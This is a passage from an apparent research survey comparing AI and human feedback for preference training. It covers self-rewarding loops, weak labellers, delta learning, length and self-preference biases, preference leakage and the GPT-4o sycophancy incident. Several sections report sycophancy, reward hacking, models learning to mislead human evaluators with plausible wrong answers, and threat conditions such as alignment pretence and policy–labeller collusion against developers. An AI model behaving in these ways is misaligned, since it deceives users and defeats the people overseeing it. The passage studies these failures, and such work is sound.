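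The loop also used a stronger outside AI judge, Claude 2, to compare versions of the model during DPO and decide when to stop training. Claude 2 therefore influenced the results even though it labelled none of the training pairs.

### What limits repeated rounds

A model can improve by training on its own scores because its answers vary in quality. If it can pick the best of four answers more often than chance, training makes its typical answer more like its best ones. This works only while the answers still differ in ways the model can judge.

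Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, compared this kind of self-scoring with scores from other models. Their reward doesn't ask for a judgement. It measures how probable a second model, the verifier, finds the policy's answer. Averaged over the policy's answers, the reward for whole answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ver}}(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ver}}\big] - H(\pi_\theta)$$

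Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ver}}$ is the verifier and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how varied the policy's answers are. Training pulls the policy toward the verifier and makes its answers less varied. If the verifier is a frozen copy of the starting policy, training can raise the reward only by concentrating the policy on answers that were already likely.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, using a version of this reward that scores each word or part of a word. Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged its answers to 805 prompts.

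| Verifier | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against Alibaba's own fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Model with random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| Copy of the policy | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a larger Google model | 70.0% | 34.0% |

In Gorbett and Shirazi's experiments, self-scoring helped, but a stronger outside model helped more. Win rates generally rose with the strength of the verifier, although a larger verifier from the policy's own family brought no extra gain. The random control model, which has no knowledge of language, still produced nearly half of the gain from self-scoring, so a small improvement after self-training may have little to do with the model's judgement. They tested only small policies and used no human evaluators.

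Repeated rounds also weaken the protection of the KL penalty. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the formula that DPO starts from applies again every time. With a labeller whose scores $r$ stay the same, the ideal policy after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{n}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

Three rounds with $\beta$ at 0.1 therefore allow as much change as one round with $\beta$ at 0.033. If the labeller scores longer answers 0.1 higher than equally good short ones, one round multiplies the probability of a longer answer relative to a shorter one by 2.7, and three rounds multiply it by 20. The formula is only approximate for a self-rewarding model, whose scores change as it trains, but it gives a reason to expect small biases to grow. The increase in answer length from M1 to M3 is consistent with this.

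Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of self-training and expect the gains to level off. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that check AI judges, most self-rewarding methods improve the answers but not the judge. As the answers get better, the same judge has to detect smaller differences between them.

Researchers have tried to improve how models judge answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics and has the model judge each step of a solution. This could help when a mistake is easier to see in one step than in the whole solution. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes making a model's different ways of judging agree. That should reduce random errors, but it would not correct a mistake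 that every way of judging shares.

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat self-improvement as making a model's behaviour match its own evaluations. They argue for more of this training, but combined with an objective based on outside data or rewards, because a model can achieve consistency trivially, for example by giving every question the same answer. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training increased sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user's opinion.

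### A small labeller trained on human preferences

A labeller can also be much weaker than the policy. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used OPT-125M, a Meta model about a hundredth the size of their largest policy, as the labeller. They trained it with SFT and DPO on part of Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue data, then had it label the remaining pairs by choosing the answer with the higher implicit DPO reward. They trained one set of policies on these labels and another on the original human labels for the same pairs.

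A large reward model gave the policies trained on OPT-125M's labels equal or higher scores on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the dialogue policies and preferred the two kinds about equally often. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so it could have missed a difference of several points. No people evaluated the answers.

This tests whether a small model can extend human labels, which is different from replacing them. OPT-125M was trained on labels from the same group of crowdworkers, much like the reward model in ordinary RLHF. Labellers with 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters performed about the same when given the same training. GPT-4, which had only a written prompt, sometimes did worse than OPT-125M. For this task, knowing what the annotators tended to prefer may have mattered more than general ability. OPT-125M still worked fairly well when trained on only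 a sixteenth of the dataset.

The AI labels matched the human labels on only 60.6 percent of pairs. Tao and Li trained policies on different subsets of the pairs to see which ones mattered.

| Training pairs | Reward-model score | Gain over the pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs labelled by OPT-125M | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Only pairs where it agreed with people | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| Only pairs where it disagreed with people | 4.01 | 1.79 |

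Training on labels that always contradicted the human labels still produced about two thirds of the full gain. Tao and Li point out that the human labels were often poor. On the disputed pairs, the large reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher 44.3 percent of the time, although by that measure the human choice was still better more often.

SFT is probably another reason the final scores are similar. Before DPO, each policy went through SFT on the answers its labeller had chosen, and the gains in the table are relative to the model before either stage. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write dialogue replies at all, which even the less-preferred answers can teach, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that OPT-125M's labels are as informative as human ones.

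Burns and colleagues had earlier found that strong models trained on a weak model's labels did noticeably worse than those trained on human labels. Tao and Li argue that the earlier study measured accuracy against noisy human choices, while theirs measured the quality of the trained model's answers. This difference matters, but the reward model and GPT-4 they used to judge quality are also imperfect.

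### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Both the labeller and the answers can be weak. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality (the "delta") between two answers, even if it could already write a better answer than either.

The bold-section experiment mentioned earlier, which used the number of bold sections as a stand-in for quality, is the clearest demonstration. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold sections. The number fell to 4.4 after SFT on answers with three sections, but rose to 81.1 after DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two. Reversing the preference cut it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The policy had learned the direction of the difference within the pairs, but 81 bold sections is far too many, so the experiment also shows that DPO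 can easily overshoot.

The researchers then tested the effect on general ability by training Llama 3.1 8B to favour its own answers over those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the order of the results fits the hypothesis.

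The main experiment replaced the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had collected answers from large models and used GPT-4o to rate them. The replacement data used the same prompts but no AI judge to compare answers. Instead, one small model wrote every preferred answer and an even smaller one wrote every rejected answer.

| Data for DPO | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Policy's average score on 11 benchmarks |
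|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several much larger models | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data. To test the labeller separately from the answers, the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the same Qwen answers. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "the larger model wins" on 80.5 percent of pairs, and the policy trained on them averaged 62.9. A much stronger labeller therefore made no clear difference here.

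The researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the ratings of preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers also mattered if they came from a model much weaker than the policy. Preferring a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. The researchers suspect this happened because DPO was pushing down rejected answers that were better than the policy's own.

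A proof for a simple classifier makes the idea more precise. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. Call the values $\alpha_c$ for the model that supplies the preferred labels, $\alpha_r$ for the one that supplies the rejected labels, and $\alpha_0$ for the policy. The policy can improve if

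$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0 N$$

The term $N$ measures how closely the difference between the two suppliers' errors aligns with the policy's errors. Suppose the suppliers have values of 0.3 and 0.2 and the policy has 0.6. Both suppliers are worse than the policy, but moving toward the first and away from the second still has a component of 0.1 in the correct direction, and the left side is 0.064. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so $N$ is usually close to zero. But for a policy at 0.95, the left side falls below 0.01, so even slightly related errors can cancel the benefit. Language models trained on similar text may well have related errors.

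### Olmo 3 and the risk of shortcuts

*Olmo 3* used this method with a larger gap between the two models, taking preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. But Qwen3 32B scored 70.9 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, higher than both the 7-billion-parameter Olmo SFT model (57.6) and the 32-billion one (66.2). Olmo 3's gains are therefore only weak evidence that a policy can learn from models worse than itself.

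Using the same two models for every pair creates a shortcut, because the policy can learn to recognize which model wrote an answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* calculates how well a single stylistic feature predicts the label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of preferred and rejected answers that have the feature. If 80 percent of the larger model's answers use headings and 30 percent of the smaller model's do, headings alone predict 75 percent of the labels. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce that percentage. In the actual pairs, Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's 82 percent of the time. In a multi-model dataset rated by an AI judge, the preferred answer was longer only 55 percent of the time.

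That judged dataset raised the average score of a small Olmo 2 model by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. This contradicts *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where data from a single Qwen pair matched the judged data for a larger Olmo 2 model. The two experiments differ in policy size, answer-writing models and training loss, so it isn't clear which result would hold elsewhere. The judged dataset also contained different answers, so its advantage doesn't come from the judge alone. Mixing answers from nine models without a judge made up some of the shortfall for three of four policies.

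The paper also mentions that Olmo 3's developers found judged pairs and size-based pairs complementary. Size-based pairs can carry unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), whose tests include size-based pairs, reports that sycophantic agreement can spread through pairs with neutral content.

### Better liked or more often correct?

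AI judges reward style as well as substance, so a rising win rate doesn't mean the answers are more often correct. The next table compares AI-judged win rates on AlpacaEval with scores on mathematics tests.

| Policy and pairs for DPO | AlpacaEval, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: its own answers over Llama 3.2 3B's | 24.9 to 25.7 | 83.7 to 84.2 (GSM8K) |
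| Tülu 3 8B: Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 12.2 to 36.1 | 76.0 to 83.4 (GSM8K) |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B: its preference data | 69.1 to 78.6 | 66.2 to 70.7 (AIME 2025) |

Unlike self-rewarding training, these runs raised both kinds of score. The Tülu result is the most informative because the policy ended up better on GSM8K than Qwen 2.5 3B, the model that wrote its preferred answers, which scored only 77.7. However, AlpacaEval accounts for about a third of Tülu's average gain over 11 benchmarks. Tülu also gained 11 points on MATH, a harder test, but Qwen 2.5 3B was much stronger than Tülu there (63.1 against 31.2), so that gain didn't come from learning from weak answers.

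Correct labels may matter less than these mathematics scores suggest. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's reasoning model Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions to 3,500 problems. They used four datasets, one for each combination of a right or wrong preferred solution with a right or wrong rejected one. Training on each dataset raised the average mathematics score from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Preferring right solutions to wrong ones worked best, but even preferring wrong solutions to right ones helped a little.

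Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. An AI judge rated the solutions on qualities such as whether each step followed from the one before. In a separate dataset, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in such ratings worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. But a model trained on reversed labels could also improve because of the extra training on mathematical text, whichever solution the labels favour. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by contrast, reversing the preferences removed the gain.

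The delta-learning benchmark gains are good evidence that weak pairs can improve a policy on problems with fixed answers. But none of the results come from human evaluators, so it is still untested whether people would prefer that policy's answers to those of a policy trained on stronger labels.

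## What faults does a model acquire from its source of feedback?

A policy learns its labeller's preferences, including those unrelated to quality. Researchers can look for these biases in the labels, in the reward model fitted to them, or in the trained policy's answers, and many have looked only at the labels. How much of a bias reaches the policy depends on the candidate answers, the training method and the length of training, so measurements on trained models are better evidence where available.

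### Longer answers

People and AI labellers both tend to choose the longer of two answers, and they did so at almost the same rate in *AlpacaFarm*. In Lee and colleagues' controlled comparison, summaries grew by about 30 characters with either kind of label, so the comparison gives no reason to treat length as a fault specific to AI feedback.

Longer answers are sometimes better, but training can lengthen them past the point where it helps. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite a 2023 experiment in which a reward model learned from people's votes on StackExchange. The policy trained against it wrote longer answers of lower quality. In their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that a reward model reduces many human aims to one number, which preserves surface traits such as length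 well. Adding words is also easier for a policy than improving its reasoning, so it tends to learn to write longer answers first.

A slight bias in the scores can become a large one in the answers. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate only 0.2 with length, and both follow bell curves. The model then gives the longer answer the higher score in about 56 percent of random pairs, which would be easy to miss. But if a developer uses the model for best-of-n sampling, the best of 4 answers is on average 0.2 standard deviations longer than a typical answer, and the best of 1,024 is 0.65 standard deviations longer. An answer of that length is longer than about three quarters of the policy's usual answers.

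An evaluator that also likes length will report the longer answers as an improvement. Length-controlled win rates correct for this with a fitted curve, much as Lee and colleagues did. In simplified form, the curve is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{policy wins})}{P(\text{policy loses})} = a + b\,d$$

Here $d$ measures how much longer the policy's answer is than the competing answer, $b$ is how strongly the evaluator favors length, and $a$ is the log-odds that the policy wins when the lengths are equal. The corrected win rate is $\sigma(a)$. As an invented example, suppose a policy wins 65 percent of comparisons, which is log-odds of 0.62, and 0.50 of that 0.62 comes from extra length. The corrected win rate is then $\sigma(0.12)$, or 53 percent.

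*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 2.0 of the AlpacaEval benchmark considerably reduces the effect of answer length. But the correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove some credit that a policy deserves. It also doesn't adjust for headings, bold text or a confident tone, and the policy still writes long answers.

### A model's own answers

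Human annotators seldom judge their own writing, but AI labellers often do, for instance when the same model is both teacher and labeller. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether this distorts their judgement. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each summarized 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by humans. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence over the two.

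In every pairing of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, each model favoured its own summary more than the other model did. The two models' confidence in their own summaries added up to more than one, whereas it would have added up to exactly one if they had agreed about quality. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. This preference is harder to interpret, because no people rated the summaries and some of the human ones may have been worse. Llama 2's results are also less reliable, since it reversed its choice in 89 percent of cases when the order of the summaries changed, compared with 25 percent for GPT-4.

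A model could favour its own text because it recognizes it, or because it writes in the style it scores highly. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5 percent of the time. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, accuracy rose above 90 percent, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose too. Swapping the labels that said who had written each summary also reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences on one of the two sets of articles, but made no clear difference on the other. The researchers consider these results evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

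The experiment measured evaluators, not policies trained on their labels. In on-policy training with a separate labeller, neither answer is the labeller's own, so it can only favour the one that more closely resembles its own writing. That bias should affect the policy less than it would in training on pairs that include the labeller's answers.

### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues measured how such traces affect evaluation. They call it preference leakage when a model scores too well because its teacher is related to its evaluator. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of two pre-trained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They compared these students in pairs, using the teachers as evaluators.

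For teachers A and B, write $W_{AB}$ for the win rate of A's student when B is the evaluator. The leakage score is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{W_{AA}-W_{AB}}{W_{AA}+W_{AB}}+\frac{W_{BB}-W_{BA}}{W_{BB}+W_{BA}}\right]$$

Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 62 percent of the time when GPT-4o is the evaluator and 38 percent when Gemini is. The first term is then 24 percent. The term equals the gap between the two win rates in percentage points whenever they average 50 percent, as they do here.

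| Teachers and evaluators | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These differences are larger than most gaps between training methods in published comparisons, so a developer could change which method wins by choosing the other evaluator.

Leakage can also occur when the teacher and evaluator are different but related models. In further tests with Mistral 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage was 8.9 percent when the evaluators were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the teachers, and 2.8 percent when the evaluators came from older series. It was about 20 percent when the teacher was a small model that had learned from the evaluator's answers. Preferences can therefore pass through an intermediate model, and developers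 seldom publish enough about their training data for outsiders to trace this.

The most relevant result for preference training comes from Li and colleagues, who first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written answers, then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers that GPT-4o or Gemini had labelled but not written. Leakage was 5.2 percent with DPO, compared with 23.6 percent with SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pairs leads to less memorization. A simpler explanation is that a label only records which of two existing answers is better, whereas a teacher's answer contains the teacher's style in every sentence. The DPO figure comes from one pair of labellers and is the average of 7.7 percent on one benchmark and 2.7 percent on the other, so part of it may be chance.

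If the difference holds up, teachers are a bigger source of inflated scores than labellers. That may have favoured SFT in the experiments where GPT-4 was both teacher and evaluator.

The evaluators favored their own students' answers even though, when asked to pick them out, they did little better than guessing and sometimes worse. But the students' answers differed recognizably, since a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82 percent of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style while keeping the content cut leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was also lowest on mathematics questions, where style matters less to the verdict.

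### How far an unrelated evaluator helps

The standard remedy is to use an evaluator from a different model family than the teacher and labeller. This evaluator still has biases, but they are less closely related to what the policy learned in training.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have a near-zero leakage score because they have similar preferences, and the score can't detect a preference that both evaluators share. This is more likely than neither model favouring its student, since both favoured their students when the rival was Gemini's. A developer who used GPT-4o as labeller and Llama 3.3 as evaluator might therefore not get much independence, even though the models come from different companies. It is safer to try several evaluators and check whether the ranking changes, and safer still to use a sample of human judgements.

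Other remedies are less reliable. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers that people had judged, where one answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-family outputs. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing that model's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the other answer. The gap was 18.3 points with a different prompt, 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason first, and 18.7 when the answers were paraphrased, even though rewriting them had helped in the earlier test. Only adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced the gap substantially, to 7.3 points.

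### Agreement with the user

Researchers trace sycophancy to human feedback more often than any other fault. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user expressed doubt, they often gave up correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. All five had been trained on human feedback, but they had much else in common, so the team looked for the cause in the preference data.

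"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or matched the user's views better. A logistic regression on these features predicted unseen human choices 71.3 percent of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 points.

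Newer work finds that much of this preference is harmless. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify both the user's claim and each answer's agreement with it. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a newer dataset with annotators from five countries.

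| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Human feedback again varies widely depending on who gives it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, whose votes also lowered safety scores in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, strongly favoured answers that supported a mistaken moral view. The annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that didn't. A reward model could still learn to reward agreement with valid claims, then reward agreement with invalid ones too. The researchers didn't train any models on these datasets, so the table doesn't show how often that happens.

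Evidence is mixed on whether optimizing against a reward model makes a language model more sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied Claude 2's reward model, which had learned from human labels on helpfulness and AI labels on harmlessness. During reinforcement learning, the feedback Claude 2 gave users became more biased towards what they liked, and it repeated their mistakes more often. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made another Claude model less likely to repeat a user's mistakes or adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

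In a further test of the reward model, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with them. The reward model scored these sycophantic answers above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, though they didn't hold the beliefs. However, they couldn't look anything up, as careful labellers could.

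### Sycophancy from an AI labeller's instructions

AI labellers can also reward agreement, possibly because of the instructions they receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched about 3,600 values and picked 20 likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a scoring rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

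They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on the judge's scores with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. For each value, they did one run that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. The trained models answered 3,328 prompts written to invite agreement, and a separate grader with a different prompt marked answers that agreed when they should have corrected the user.

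| Training steps | Inappropriate agreement, value rewarded minus opposite rewarded |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 points |
| 250 | +1.07 points |
| 500 | +1.66 points |
| 1,000 | +2.95 points |

The rubrics stayed the same throughout, so the gap grew because training continued. The gap showed no sign of levelling off. By the end, all 20 pairs of runs differed in the same direction. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

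These effects are modest, and the values were chosen to produce them. The model agreed inappropriately 37.9 percent of the time with a neutral rubric and 39.9 percent when the judge rewarded the selected values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can teach sycophancy, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary AI feedback does so. It also had no runs with human labels. If a rubric teaches sycophancy, a developer can read and rewrite it, which isn't possible with the preferences of thousands of website visitors.

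### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy from user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

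OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight. A longer post on 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

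To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.88 overall and the flattering one 0.64. If it has 40 percent, the honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72. Training then rewards the policy for flattery, even though neither signal has become worse.

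The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI trusted that result over the testers and released the model.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured success by side-by-side preferences, usage, and the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had trained on, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. The same problem arises with AI feedback when one model is both labeller and evaluator.

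The case is strong evidence that user feedback can cause trouble in a real product, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no runs with individual changes removed. It also didn't say whether the main signal came from people, AI models or both, so the case isn't evidence that AI labels would have been safer. Memory may also have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that putting a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, more than twice the gap their rubrics produced.

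### Answers that convince without being right

A person who can't check an answer may reward it for looking correct, and the model could learn to hide its mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems, all with known correct answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then had people judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

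For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar answers and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
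| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people much less.

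Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, they say they don't question the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

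One failed replication doesn't settle all three experiments, but it's a good reason not to quote 24 points as the usual effect of RLHF. If the bugs affected only training, the human judgements still show that a policy trained on a faulty reward can produce wrong answers that fool people. It remains unclear whether ordinary RLHF has this effect, and how strong it is.

The test also did not include a policy trained on AI labels. An AI labeller is less constrained by time than a reader with a three-minute limit, but GPT-4 also accepted wrong solutions to mathematics questions, so replacing human labellers with AI might only change which mistakes are missed.

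### Faults that both sources share

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered seven conditions that could make safety methods fail. Five affect both RLHF and RLAIF. For example, both methods could fail if a model only pretends to have the intended values during training, or if judging a task is hardly easier than doing it. A sixth condition, a high cost of using the method, affects neither. The seventh, collusion between the policy and the AI labeller against the developers, affects only RLAIF, because it can't happen if people provide the feedback.

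This argument is based on how the methods work rather than on measurements, and the paper calls it exploratory. Some entries are debatable. The paper predicts that RLAIF will fail if a new model suddenly becomes much more capable than its labeller, partly because nobody had shown RLAIF working with a much weaker labeller. Tao and Li had some success with a labeller one hundredth the size of the policy, although that labeller had first learned from human labels.

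AI feedback probably also shares faults with human feedback, because AI labellers have often gone through preference training themselves and may pass on human tastes together with their own. Wang and colleagues describe the target of RLAIF as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values. On that view, AI feedback keeps the weaknesses of human feedback and adds further error.

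Shared biases limit what mixing human and AI feedback can achieve. If people and the AI labeller both prefer longer answers, comparing their labels won't reveal the bias, because they agree. The Claude 2 reward model was trained on both kinds of feedback and still favoured some sycophantic answers.

A policy can acquire traits specific to its labeller from the labels alone, as the 5.2 percent leakage after DPO suggests, though the effect is small. Traits can also pass through another model's answers when the preference pairs include them. Sycophantic agreement can spread even through pairs with neutral content, so removing prompts about opinions or beliefs would not reliably prevent a model from learning to agree too readily. Developers need to test the trained policy for sycophancy directly.

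## What does AI feedback cost, and when are human labels worth adding?

A language model can judge hundreds of thousands of answers for less than a small human-labelling contract costs. Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't remove its biases, but adding a modest number of human labels can remove some of them, depending on which pairs people label and how the developer uses those labels.

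### From prompts to preference pairs

UltraFeedback, which scored highest in Ivison and colleagues' comparison of datasets, is a typical large AI-feedback project. In 2023 its developers gathered about 64,000 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, so that the answers would vary in quality and style. GPT-4 then rated every answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed the instructions.

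To make a preference pair, a developer averages each answer's scores and matches the top answer with a random lower-rated one. Suppose the averages are 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.5 (invented numbers). The developer labels the 4.5 answer as preferred whether the other answer averaged 4.0 or 2.5, so the label doesn't show how large the difference was.

Rating is also cheaper than comparing when there are many answers per prompt. Four answers need four ratings, but they form six pairs, which require twelve comparisons if the labeller reads each pair in both orders. But Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons often favour different answers.

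UltraFeedback's answers came from models other than the policy that a developer later trains on them. For Tülu 3, released in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI kept the same scheme, with GPT-4o rating the answers, but had its own SFT model write some of them. Some pairs therefore compare the policy's own answer with another model's. Lambert considers such on-policy data especially important because every model family has its own patterns of writing. But the policy keeps changing, so a developer who wants current pairs has to keep buying labels.

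UltraFeedback's four qualities are the same for a poem and a tax question. Newer rubric-based scoring uses separate criteria for each prompt. A chapter summary from the technical publisher Manning says that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without clearly checkable answers, such as scientific reasoning and creative writing. In a simple version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

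$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 if the AI judge marks the answer as meeting criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. For example, a rubric for a letter appealing against a parking fine might give a weight of 3 to stating the grounds for appeal, 1 to giving the date of the fine and 1 to staying under 200 words. A letter that meets only the first two criteria scores 0.8.

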